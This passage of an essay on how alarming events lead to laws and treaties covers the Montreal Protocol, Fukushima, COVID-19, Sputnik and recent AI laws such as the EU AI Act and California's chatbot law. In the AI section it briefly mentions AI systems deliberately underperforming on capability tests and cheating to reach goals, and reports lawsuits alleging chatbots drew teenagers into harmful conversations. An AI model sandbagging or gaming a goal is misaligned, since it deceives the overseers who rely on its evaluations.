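By the mid-1980s refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the CFC sales lost to the aerosol ban. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if production kept growing, and nearly every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance and then DuPont announced support for international limits.

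In its position statement, DuPont attributed its new position to the renewed growth in CFC use and scientists' inability to name a safe rate of growth. It still saw no immediate danger and did not mention the Antarctic hole. But according to a newsletter by the environmentalist Peter Montague, a spokesman attributed the new position partly to the 40 percent drop in ozone over the South Pole. The company may have left the hole out of its statement because scientists had not agreed on the cause, but the spokesman's remark suggests that people at the company were thinking about it.

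DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a treaty. Because of the aerosol ban, American producers had too many plants and had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, mainly to European companies whose governments had not imposed similar bans. The real price of CFCs had been flat for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. Customers were unlikely to resist the higher price because refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. A treaty would create a market for substitutes and bind European producers, while purely American rules would have let them take more of the market, as they had in the 1970s.

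CFC substitutes were only partly ready. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives made the politics easier long before 1987. That is true of spray cans. But for refrigeration, DuPont had published a list of candidate chemicals in 1980 and estimated in 1986 that it could introduce some of them in about five years, given the right incentives. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, found no sign that the industry had been secretly developing them. DuPont resumed its research only in 1986, when international rules looked likely. European producers suspected secret work and feared that an American breakthrough lay behind DuPont's change of mind.

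The strongest late opposition in the United States came from inside the government. In the spring of 1987 some officials tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and President Reagan personally reaffirmed his support for strong controls. The CFC industry, which had already accepted a treaty, stayed out of the campaign.

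### The bargain at Montreal

Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986. The European Community was the main opponent, and Benedick recalls finding an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted.

The Europeans wanted to limit only production, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, explained the American concern in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Europe exported about 40 percent of its output, so its companies could have met a production limit by cutting exports, which would have kept their customers at home supplied while importing countries ran short. Reinstein and a European official worked out a compromise over dinner in Geneva. It limited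 both production and consumption, with some flexibility for companies that closed plants. Neither man had permission to propose it, so they asked a Swedish negotiator to do so.

Negotiators based the size of the cuts on the models. Scientists told them that if CFC production grew by 3 percent a year, the world would lose about 10 percent of its ozone in less than 75 years. A freeze would keep the average loss to 2 percent or less, but the loss would reach 4 percent at the latitude of New York and 7 percent at that of Oslo. To keep losses in the north within the range of natural variation, governments would have to go beyond a freeze.

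On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze the use of the main CFCs in industrialised countries at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 percent and, by 1999, 50 percent. It also froze the use of halons, related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

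### Whether the hole caused the treaty

The length of the delay in the ozone case depends on which events mark its start and end.

| Date | Step | Time from the discovery paper |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1974 | Molina and Rowland's warning | nearly 11 years before |
| 1978 | American ban on most CFC aerosols | about 7 years before |
| 22 March 1985 | Vienna Convention | 8 weeks before |
| 16 May 1985 | Discovery paper in *Nature* | – |
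| 16 September 1987 | Montreal Protocol signed | 2 years 4 months after |
| 1 January 1989 | Protocol in force | 3 years 7 months after |
| 29 June 1990 | London agreement to end CFC production by 2000 | 5 years 1 month after |
| 1 January 1996 | Final deadline for industrialised countries | 10 years 7 months after |

The delay before the event was nearly eleven years, and the delay after it was 28 months. After ten full years without a treaty, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance of one in the next year and about an 18 percent chance within 28 months. The short delay is therefore weaker evidence that the event mattered than in the earlier cases, even before accounting for the Vienna resolution. For talks with a mandate and a target date, a yearly chance of 1 in 3 seems reasonable, which gives about a 61 percent chance of a treaty within 28 months. Governments adopted the protocol in the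 year they had chosen before anyone outside a small group had heard of the hole.

Benedick's account fits these dates. He calls the protocol preventive action rather than a response to harmful events. He says most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not match the theory and might have had natural causes. Albritton confirms that nobody offered the research on the hole as a reason for the protocol, since scientists had not reached a consensus. In Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*, David Fahey, who took part in the research flights over Antarctica, says governments had signed "without knowing for sure what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole".

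Maxwell and Briscoe accept that the science was unsettled but think the hole broke the political stalemate anyway, calling it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". Reinstein, who attended the negotiations, also lists the discovery among the big events that affected them. Benedick's account conflicts less with Maxwell and Briscoe's than it seems to, because he mainly addresses what negotiators could cite as evidence, while they mainly address why governments became willing to give negotiators stronger instructions.

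The forecasts give another reason to think the hole mattered. Albritton says the projected 10 percent loss was a very strong motive for the Montreal meeting. But around 1980 the Academy had predicted a larger loss, 16 percent, and neither wider American controls nor a treaty had followed. By 1987, however, CFC production was growing again, DuPont had come to support a treaty, and the public had seen the hole. These causes are hard to separate because alarm over the hole made American regulation more likely, and the prospect of regulation was one of DuPont's reasons for wanting a treaty.

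*The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, also by Grundmann, argues that two rival networks of officials, scientists and companies competed for years, and that one won by attracting allies from the other. Grundmann rejects the theories that DuPont's search for profit or a consensus of experts produced the treaty. The hole probably helped the advocates of controls recruit allies from the rival network. The journalist Eugene Linden similarly calls the popular history, which starts in 1985, "airbrushed" because it omits the years of argument that came first.

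The ozone hole probably had little effect on whether there would be a protocol and more on how strict it was. Before 1985, one side proposed an aerosol ban and the other a cap on production capacity. In 1987, both accepted a 50 percent cut covering every use. But the hole cannot explain the exact terms, which came from atmospheric models and bargaining between Washington and Brussels.

### The proof and the full phase-out

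While diplomats finished the text in Montreal, American scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane from southern Chile into the ozone hole. On 16 September, the day of the signing, its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide rising to about 500 times its normal level as ozone fell sharply, according to C&EN (1988), the magazine of the American Chemical Society. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, so finding so much of it where ozone was disappearing was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. The scientists announced their first results about two weeks later.

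In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reanalysed the measurements from satellites and ground stations, confirmed that CFCs and halons had caused the hole. It also found that ozone had fallen over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most of the signatories' citizens lived. The loss there was 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, and up to 6 percent in winter. The models that informed the treaty had predicted neither the hole nor the northern loss.

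DuPont reversed its position within days. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, had refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and when it reported, he and Steed told their managers that DuPont would have to end almost all CFC production. The company announced on 24 March that it would do so. One of its officials later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, however, that DuPont had already chosen substitutes in 1986, so the decision only brought forward a change it had planned.

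Commercial motives do not fully explain DuPont's decision to leave the CFC business, however. Its profits from CFCs were 50 percent higher in 1987 than in 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Its main replacement for refrigeration still had to pass years of safety tests, and the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont had declined to take this risk three weeks earlier, and it seems to have changed its position mainly because of new evidence.

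The hole affected the later treaty much more directly than it affected the first. Scientists calculated that the Antarctic loss would be permanent if governments only stabilised atmospheric chlorine. Ozone there had shown no effect until chlorine passed about two parts per billion, and by 1988 the level was about three and rising. To close the hole, governments had to bring the level back down to two, a target that the global averages had not provided. Halving emissions would not be enough to do that, so they needed a nearly complete phase-out.

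In September 1988 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said for the first time that governments had to go beyond the Montreal terms. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. They also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, because those countries had used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs and objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. The London agreement came 27 months after the Ozone Trends Panel's report, almost exactly the same time as between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol.

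Members tightened the protocol further, and faster, because the negotiators had designed it for revision. They had scheduled a scientific review for 1989 and a meeting for 1990. A two-thirds majority could shorten the timetable for substances already covered, and the change bound every member without new ratification. In 1992 members used this rule to move the deadline for CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

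Costs were lower than the industry had predicted, partly because many users never bought DuPont's substitutes. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. By 2017 countries had stopped 99 percent of the production that the protocol covers, and only about 15 percent of the former uses had moved to other fluorinated gases. Some of those gases are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them. Andersen and colleagues expect ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine to return to their pre-1980 levels around the middle of this century, and the ozone layer to recover by the end of the century.

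## Disasters that changed little, and what set the effective ones apart

The thalidomide births, the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl and the ozone hole are famous partly because laws or treaties followed them. Events that briefly alarmed people and changed nothing seldom appear in histories of regulation. A list of famous cases therefore makes focusing events look more powerful than they are, and can mislead people about why some of them worked.

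Historians can't tell what makes an alarming event lead to laws without also studying events that didn't. Suppose 100 alarming events happen and ten lead to laws. If television showed the victims in nine of those ten, a historian who studied only the ten might conclude that pictures of victims produce laws. But if television also showed the victims in 81 of the other 90, the pictures made no difference, since they were equally common in both groups.

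*The Option Space* reduced selection bias by comparing events that led to different amounts of international cooperation. But it picked events often mentioned in debates about AI governance, which tend to be famous. A stronger test would look at how governments responded to every disaster of a certain kind.

### Natural disasters in 85 countries

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether countries that suffered more or worse disasters than usual from floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards then improved their policies for reducing disaster risk.

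The researchers measured policy change using ratings from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations plan. Every two years, participating governments rated their own progress on 22 tasks from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015. A positive result meant that policy had improved by the government's own assessment.

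They used EM-DAT, an international disaster database, to total each country's events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007–2011. They divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, because a storm that is routine in one country would be exceptional in another. A result above 1 meant that the figure was higher than the country's average. They repeated the analysis with averages going back 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

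Policy improved in 63 of the 85 countries and got worse in 17, but disasters did not explain the difference. Countries that had suffered more than usual tended to report slightly less improvement, though the correlation was very weak. This was still true after the researchers controlled for income, type of hazard and each country's starting score.

Individual countries varied widely. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times its 30-year average, largely because of the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, yet its policy score did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the study. Thailand's losses were about eight times its average, but it reported almost no change. The largest gain, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

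One weakness of the study is that officials scored their own governments and nobody outside checked the scores, although the researchers point out that no money depended on them. The scale also misses some reforms. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 in direct response to the 2011 disaster, but the Hyogo tasks were about natural hazards in general, and Japan's score stayed the same. Averaging 22 tasks over four years could also hide a single law passed after a flood.

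The comparison was also limited, because all 85 countries had some natural disasters in 2007–2011. The researchers were therefore comparing bad periods with milder ones, and if even a moderate disaster is enough to get a government's attention, they could not have detected the effect. Natural disasters such as earthquakes also differ from thalidomide and the Exxon Valdez, which each involved a company that the public could blame.

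Even so, the study is good evidence that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to whether policy will change. Nohrstedt and colleagues think the politics that follow explain this. Leaders may promise reform or reassure people that the existing system is sound, and where an issue is already polarised, each side will use the disaster to support what it believed before. Wanner (2020), in *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance under the Hyogo Framework*, lists mechanisms that hold governments to account and governments' capacity to govern as two other suggested drivers of reform, both unrelated to severity.

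### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami that left Japan's score unchanged also cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. Japan's regulators eventually rated the accident at 7, the highest level on the international scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before. The IAEA responded nearly as quickly as it had in 1986. Its board adopted an action plan on 13 September 2011, six months after the accident, and its 151 member states endorsed it unanimously nine days later (IAEA, 2011).

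This time, however, every step was voluntary. Dahl, who covered the board's vote for Reuters, described a split between governments that wanted stronger international commitments and those that wanted to keep safety a national matter. Several governments complained that the proposals had become too weak. According to DW's *'Too weak'* (2011), Germany's representative regretted how vague the plan was, and the agency could inspect a reactor only "upon request" of the country concerned.

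According to Hibbs's *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015), Russia and Switzerland proposed compulsory safety standards and reviews soon after the Fukushima accident, but China, India and the United States rejected them as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland tried again in December 2013 by proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The convention, drawn up in response to Chernobyl, commits its members to general principles and to reviewing one another's reports every three years, but it has no means of enforcement. In 2010, months before the accident, Japan had assured the other members that it was implementing the convention.

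The Swiss amendment would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and to avoid long-term contamination if one happened. It would have applied the same objectives to existing plants. Governments with older reactors, above all the United States, objected to this second requirement, arguing that they would have to close those reactors because modern safety features would cost too much or would not fit. European governments saw the amendment as much less of a threat because they had long made plant owners upgrade continually, which the owners could afford in the regulated markets of the time.

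By 2014 Russia had joined the opposition to the Swiss initiative. Its relations with the United States were at their worst since the Cold War because of the crisis in Ukraine, but diplomats quoted by Swissinfo said the two governments were working together to stop the initiative. The United States had the most reactors, and Russia exported the most. On 9 February 2015 a conference in Vienna concluded that it could not agree on the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration of principles instead. France's nuclear regulator considered this a setback.

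The Option Space contrasts the voluntary plan that followed Fukushima with the two binding conventions that followed Chernobyl, an accident with the same top rating. The responses were more alike than this suggests, because the 1986 conventions, which were still in force in 2011, also set no standards for reactors. After both disasters, governments agreed to share information but refused to let others decide which of their reactors were safe enough.

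Fukushima changed a good deal within individual countries. Germany voted that summer to close all its reactors by 2022. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the Vienna conference records that nearly every member with nuclear plants had reassessed them against extreme events or promised to, and that the reassessments had led to additional safety measures. The agency later concluded that its action plan had made plants safer, although it was judging its own work (Kraev, 2015, *Post-Fukushima Action Plan Has Delivered Concrete Results, Says IAEA*). After Three Mile Island, too, most of the changes had come from regulators and operators.

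### COVID-19

COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts. It was too gradual and widespread to fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and DeLeo and colleagues point out that American officials also knew about it before the public did. China reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and American health agencies were preparing for the virus in the first week of January, but most Americans probably paid little attention until the end of February.

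Congress passed eleven laws on the COVID-19 pandemic between March and August 2020, one of which authorised $2 trillion in economic relief. All eleven addressed the pandemic's effects by funding tests, sick leave, loans and similar support, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. While the pandemic was still going on, DeLeo and colleagues expected that once it receded, Congress would reform public health, perhaps on the scale of the changes after September 11.

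The main attempts at prevention have been international and slow. In December 2021 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. On 1 June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, to improve information sharing, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament. The amendments became binding in September 2025, but not on the United States, which had rejected them that July. The American government claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025) that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, called the rejection misguided.

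WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty, on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of talks (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). Governments cannot sign it until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes and in return get fair access to the vaccines and medicines companies develop from them. In May 2026 the members gave themselves up to another year to finish the annex (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). That September, one of the agreement's architects warned about the delays (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November the members repeated that they intended to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

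Nobody has settled where the covid-19 virus came from. In June 2025 a panel of 27 experts concluded that the available evidence pointed to an animal source (WHO, 2025). But the panel could not exclude a laboratory leak, because China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the city's laboratories. The American government blames a leak (The White House, *Lab Leak*, 2025). The argument flared up again in July 2026, when the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, formerly the American government's leading expert on infectious diseases, prompted new coverage, including *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026).

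The Option Space considers this uncertainty a notable barrier to rapid cooperation like that after Chernobyl. That is plausible for prevention, since an animal source would call for controls on the wildlife trade and a leak would call for stricter laboratory safety rules. It is less convincing for the Pandemic Agreement, because countries need to share samples and vaccines wherever a virus comes from. The annex is late because they disagree about the terms. During the pandemic, rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens, and COVAX, the scheme for distributing them fairly, fell short.

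SARS, a much smaller outbreak of a related virus, led to binding rules sooner. It killed fewer than 800 people in 2002–04, and the WHO's members adopted a stronger version of the International Health Regulations in May 2005. They had asked for a revision in 1995, so much of the work was under way before the outbreak. Ebola, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014, led to calls for better preparation but no new binding agreement.

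The pandemic may also have made it harder for later disasters to hold people's attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, which unlike DeLeo and his colleagues treats COVID-19 as a focusing event, measured a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after it. Searches were significantly lower for the storms during and after the pandemic. It attributes this to the pandemic's flood of information, misinformation and political division. Six storms per period is a small sample, though, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in where they land. People may also have moved some of their searching from Google to social media.

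### Sputnik and the turn towards a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but it alarmed Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The launch fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than COVID-19 does because it was sudden and the first of its kind, it revealed a possible harm to a particular country, and the public learned of it at the same time as most officials.

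President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not make him more worried about national security, but Congress and the press disagreed. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson opened hearings in November. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July 1958, 298 days after the launch, and in September he signed one funding more teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The armed forces hurried their missile programmes. In the 1960 election John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", although the United States was actually ahead.

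In January 1958 Eisenhower also proposed restraint, suggesting to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes. The Soviet government would not discuss space separately from American missile bases abroad, much as it later refused to separate the hotline from general disarmament. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, did not open for signature until January 1967, more than nine years after Sputnik.

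A focusing event draws attention to a danger, but people still have to decide what the danger is. After Sputnik, most American politicians thought it was falling behind the Soviet Union, and the remedy was to go faster. Sputnik frightened the American government but delighted the Soviet one, so only the Americans had a reason to want limits. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders with the same prospect, a war that neither could control.

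In Birkland's view, the response to September 11 was also misdirected. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had worked reasonably well, so he saw no reason for a major reorganisation. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles floods and hurricanes, into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its responsibility for preparedness. Attention and money shifted to terrorism. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the government's response in New Orleans, and the next year Congress restored FEMA's lost functions.

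The attacks were not the only cause. The Bush administration had already ended Project Impact, a programme that helped towns reduce damage from natural disasters, and Katrina might have overwhelmed the earlier FEMA too. But terrorism gave officials a reason to neglect a hazard that was certain to return.

### The delays side by side

The table gives the delays for the historical cases in chronological order. Each delay after the event ends when the first binding measure was adopted or signed, not when it took effect.

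| Event | Delay before the event | First binding measure | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | about 4 years | US drug law of 1938 | 8 months |
| Sputnik, 1957 | no earlier warning to count from | law creating NASA | 298 days |
| Thalidomide in Britain, 1961 | no clear start | Medicines Act | nearly 7 years |
| Thalidomide in the US, 1962 | 2 years 7 months | US drug law of 1962 | 87 days |
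| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | about 4 years | hotline agreement | 241 days |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | over 8½ years | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 287 days |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 18 months | new NRC safety requirements | 17 months at most |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | nearly 11 years | Montreal Protocol | 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | no clear start | conventions on warning and assistance | 5 months |
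| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | just under 14 years | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| SARS, 2003 | nearly 8 years | revised health regulations | about 2 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | nearly 25 years, from Chernobyl | no binding international reactor standards | over 15 years so far |
| COVID-19, 2019 | about 5 years, from Ebola | amended health regulations | 4 years 5 months |

The number of deaths does not predict how long action took after an event. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, while the deadliest event in the table was followed by one of the longest waits. A long delay before an event also did not mean a long delay after it. The test ban had been stuck for more than eight years but was signed within ten months of the crisis. The warning from Davis-Besse was 18 months old when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the main rule on emergency plans came nearly 18 months after the accident.

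Several entries depend on which measure counts as the response. Fukushima has the longest delay because its entry counts international reactor standards. If it counted Germany's decision to close its plants, the delay would be a few months. The hotline was a quick response to the missile crisis, but it addressed only a small part of the danger the crisis revealed. The response to Sputnik took 298 days and the test ban took 287, but the two measures had opposite aims.

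### Testing the five conditions

The Option Space proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after an alarming event, and argues that they need to be in place beforehand. They are clear attribution, a solution that is already available, an established body with the expertise to act, political alignment, and harm that crosses borders. The last can't apply to a national law such as the Oil Pollution Act, so the table below broadens it to harm that reaches the people who decide, meaning harm, or an immediate threat of it, to their own country.

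Six of the cases led to binding measures within about two years and four months, and three did not. The third failure is American school shootings, which DeLeo and colleagues cite as events that attract attention but do not often change policy. These ratings are rough judgments, and others would rate some cases differently.

| Case | Clear attribution | Ready solution | Body able to act | Harm reaches deciders | Alignment before | Alignment after |
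|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (US) | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Missile crisis (hotline) | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Three Mile Island | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Ozone hole | no | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Chernobyl | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Exxon Valdez | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Fukushima (binding standards) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
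| COVID-19 (prevention) | no | partly | yes | yes | no | partly |
| School shootings (US) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Governments can act on a hazard before its cause is proven. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown what caused the ozone hole, and the proof later led to the full phase-out of CFCs. But knowing the cause isn't enough on its own to bring about action, since nobody doubted what had happened at Fukushima or who had carried out school shootings.

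A solution was ready in two of the three failures. The IAEA already had detailed safety standards when Fukushima happened, and Switzerland wanted only to make their objectives binding. Some ready solutions go unadopted for years because a powerful group dislikes them, as the oil spill bill did. A ready proposal may also fit the event badly, as the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work did.

All nine cases had a body able to act, so the table cannot show whether one is needed. The IAEA handled both Chernobyl and Fukushima, with different results, and the WHO revised its regulations much faster after SARS than after COVID-19. The best evidence that an existing body matters is Britain's slow response to thalidomide, since Britain had to design a regulatory system while Congress only had to strengthen one.

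Harm to decision-makers has not always led to effective action, and governments have sometimes acted without it. Such harm may explain why Chernobyl's fallout influenced foreign governments more than Fukushima's did. But COVID-19 put the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, in intensive care and President Trump in hospital, and neither country then led a successful effort to prevent the next pandemic. Thalidomide injured few Americans, yet Congress acted within three months of learning how close the country had come to a disaster.

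Political alignment comes closest to separating the successes from the failures, but only in the last column, which describes the situation after the event. In the column before it, none of the nine cases has a clear yes. Senators were weakening the drug bill weeks before the thalidomide story, and the House and Senate had disagreed about oil spills for 14 years. In these cases the event helped produce the alignment, so it was not already in place. Alignment is also hard to judge without looking at the outcome, because the usual sign that politicians agreed on a law is that they passed it.

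The parties also have to be aligned on the particular measure. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they set up the hotline. In 2014 the United States and Russia were close to enemies again, but they agreed well enough to block the Swiss amendment. After school shootings, each side of the American gun debate uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's.

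Nine cases can't settle much. Suppose a condition has no effect but is present in two-thirds of all alarming events. The chance that it is present in all six successes is (2/3)^6, or about 9 percent. With five such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one is present in every success is 1 − (1 − 0.088)^5, or about 37 percent. Someone who studied only the successes would therefore have a good chance of mistaking a useless condition for an essential one.

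Including failures makes the test stronger. If a condition that has no effect is present in six of the nine cases, the chance that those are exactly the six successes is 1 in 84. Such a match would be impressive if someone had rated the condition without knowing the outcomes, but historians nearly always know them. The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions overlap and calls them a "rough map" of what might matter. A better test would apply Nohrstedt's approach to accidents. Researchers would take every serious accident in one industry, have people rate the five conditions from what was known on the day of the accident, and then count the binding measures adopted in the next two years, the period Birkland used.

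## ChatGPT, chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes

By the middle of 2026, three kinds of AI event had led to new laws. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its sudden popularity changed a European law that officials were already drafting. Families sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers, and California regulated the products within a year. Fake sexual images of schoolgirls and of the singer Taylor Swift helped persuade Congress to act.

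ChatGPT, the chatbot deaths and the sexual deepfakes all led to laws, so they have the same selection problem as any list of famous disasters. The Option Space mentions recent AI incidents that led to no international action, including cases where systems deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities or cheated to reach a goal.

### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months. The release itself hurt nobody, and it only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials learned of it at the same time as the public, but any harm it revealed was in the future and not tied to a particular place. Sputnik is the closest earlier case, since it also alarmed people by showing what a technology could do. Specialists learned less from ChatGPT than the public did, because OpenAI had been selling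 access to similar language models since 2020.

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It therefore hardly covered models with many uses, such as drafting legal briefs and writing software. Member governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT came out. Their common position, adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, extended some requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details for later.

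The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the companies that train the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. Every company that supplies a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Suppliers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

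The EU's AI Act became law on 13 June 2024, 561 days after ChatGPT's release. The EU had proposed it 19 months before that release, so ChatGPT can't explain why the EU regulated AI, but it probably explains much of the chapter on general-purpose models. Governments had planned to settle those rules later, and without ChatGPT they would have had less reason to do so in 2023.

International results were weaker. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that the most advanced models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and other countries set up their own. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

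The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. But the drafting committee had started work before ChatGPT's release, and the convention is about human rights and democracy and exempts national defence. Four years after the release, governments still had no treaty limiting the development of dangerous AI.

### The teenagers' deaths and SB 243

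Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot from Character.AI, a company whose users create AI characters and talk to them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she alleges that Character.AI used addictive design and inappropriate content to draw him in. Few people had connected his death with a chatbot before she sued, so the lawsuit was the focusing event, much as the Washington Post's story was for thalidomide.

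NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes a case earlier than Setzer's. Juliana, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, and her family learned what Character.AI's chatbots had written to her only when the police examined her phone.

Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 243, a California bill on "companion chatbots", on 30 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* credits Raine's death and leaked documents about "romantic" and "sensual" chats between Meta's chatbot and children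 with drawing new attention to the bill.

The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September 2025, and the Senate by 33 to 3 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, just under twelve months after Garcia's lawsuit and about seven weeks after the Raines'. Legislators already had the bill ready to pass when Raine died, so the death can't explain why it existed. The oil spill bill was in a similar position when the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

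The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service for users who express thoughts of either. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

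SB 243 doesn't cover customer service bots, most voice assistants or video game characters that keep to the game. Garcia welcomed it as a guarantee that a chatbot could no longer discuss suicide with a child, but the text requires a protocol, which can fail. Newsom did not sign another bill that child advocates supported, according to *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (Lecher, 2025). Padilla's office called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the nation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as one of the first few laws on companion chatbots and the first with protections designed for minors.

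Suicide seldom has a single cause, and companies dispute how much their products contributed. In January 2026, Character.AI settled with several families, including Setzer's and Juliana's, so no court ruled on their claims. California's legislators acted without waiting for a ruling, much as governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had proof of what caused the ozone hole.

### More laws and lawsuits in 2026

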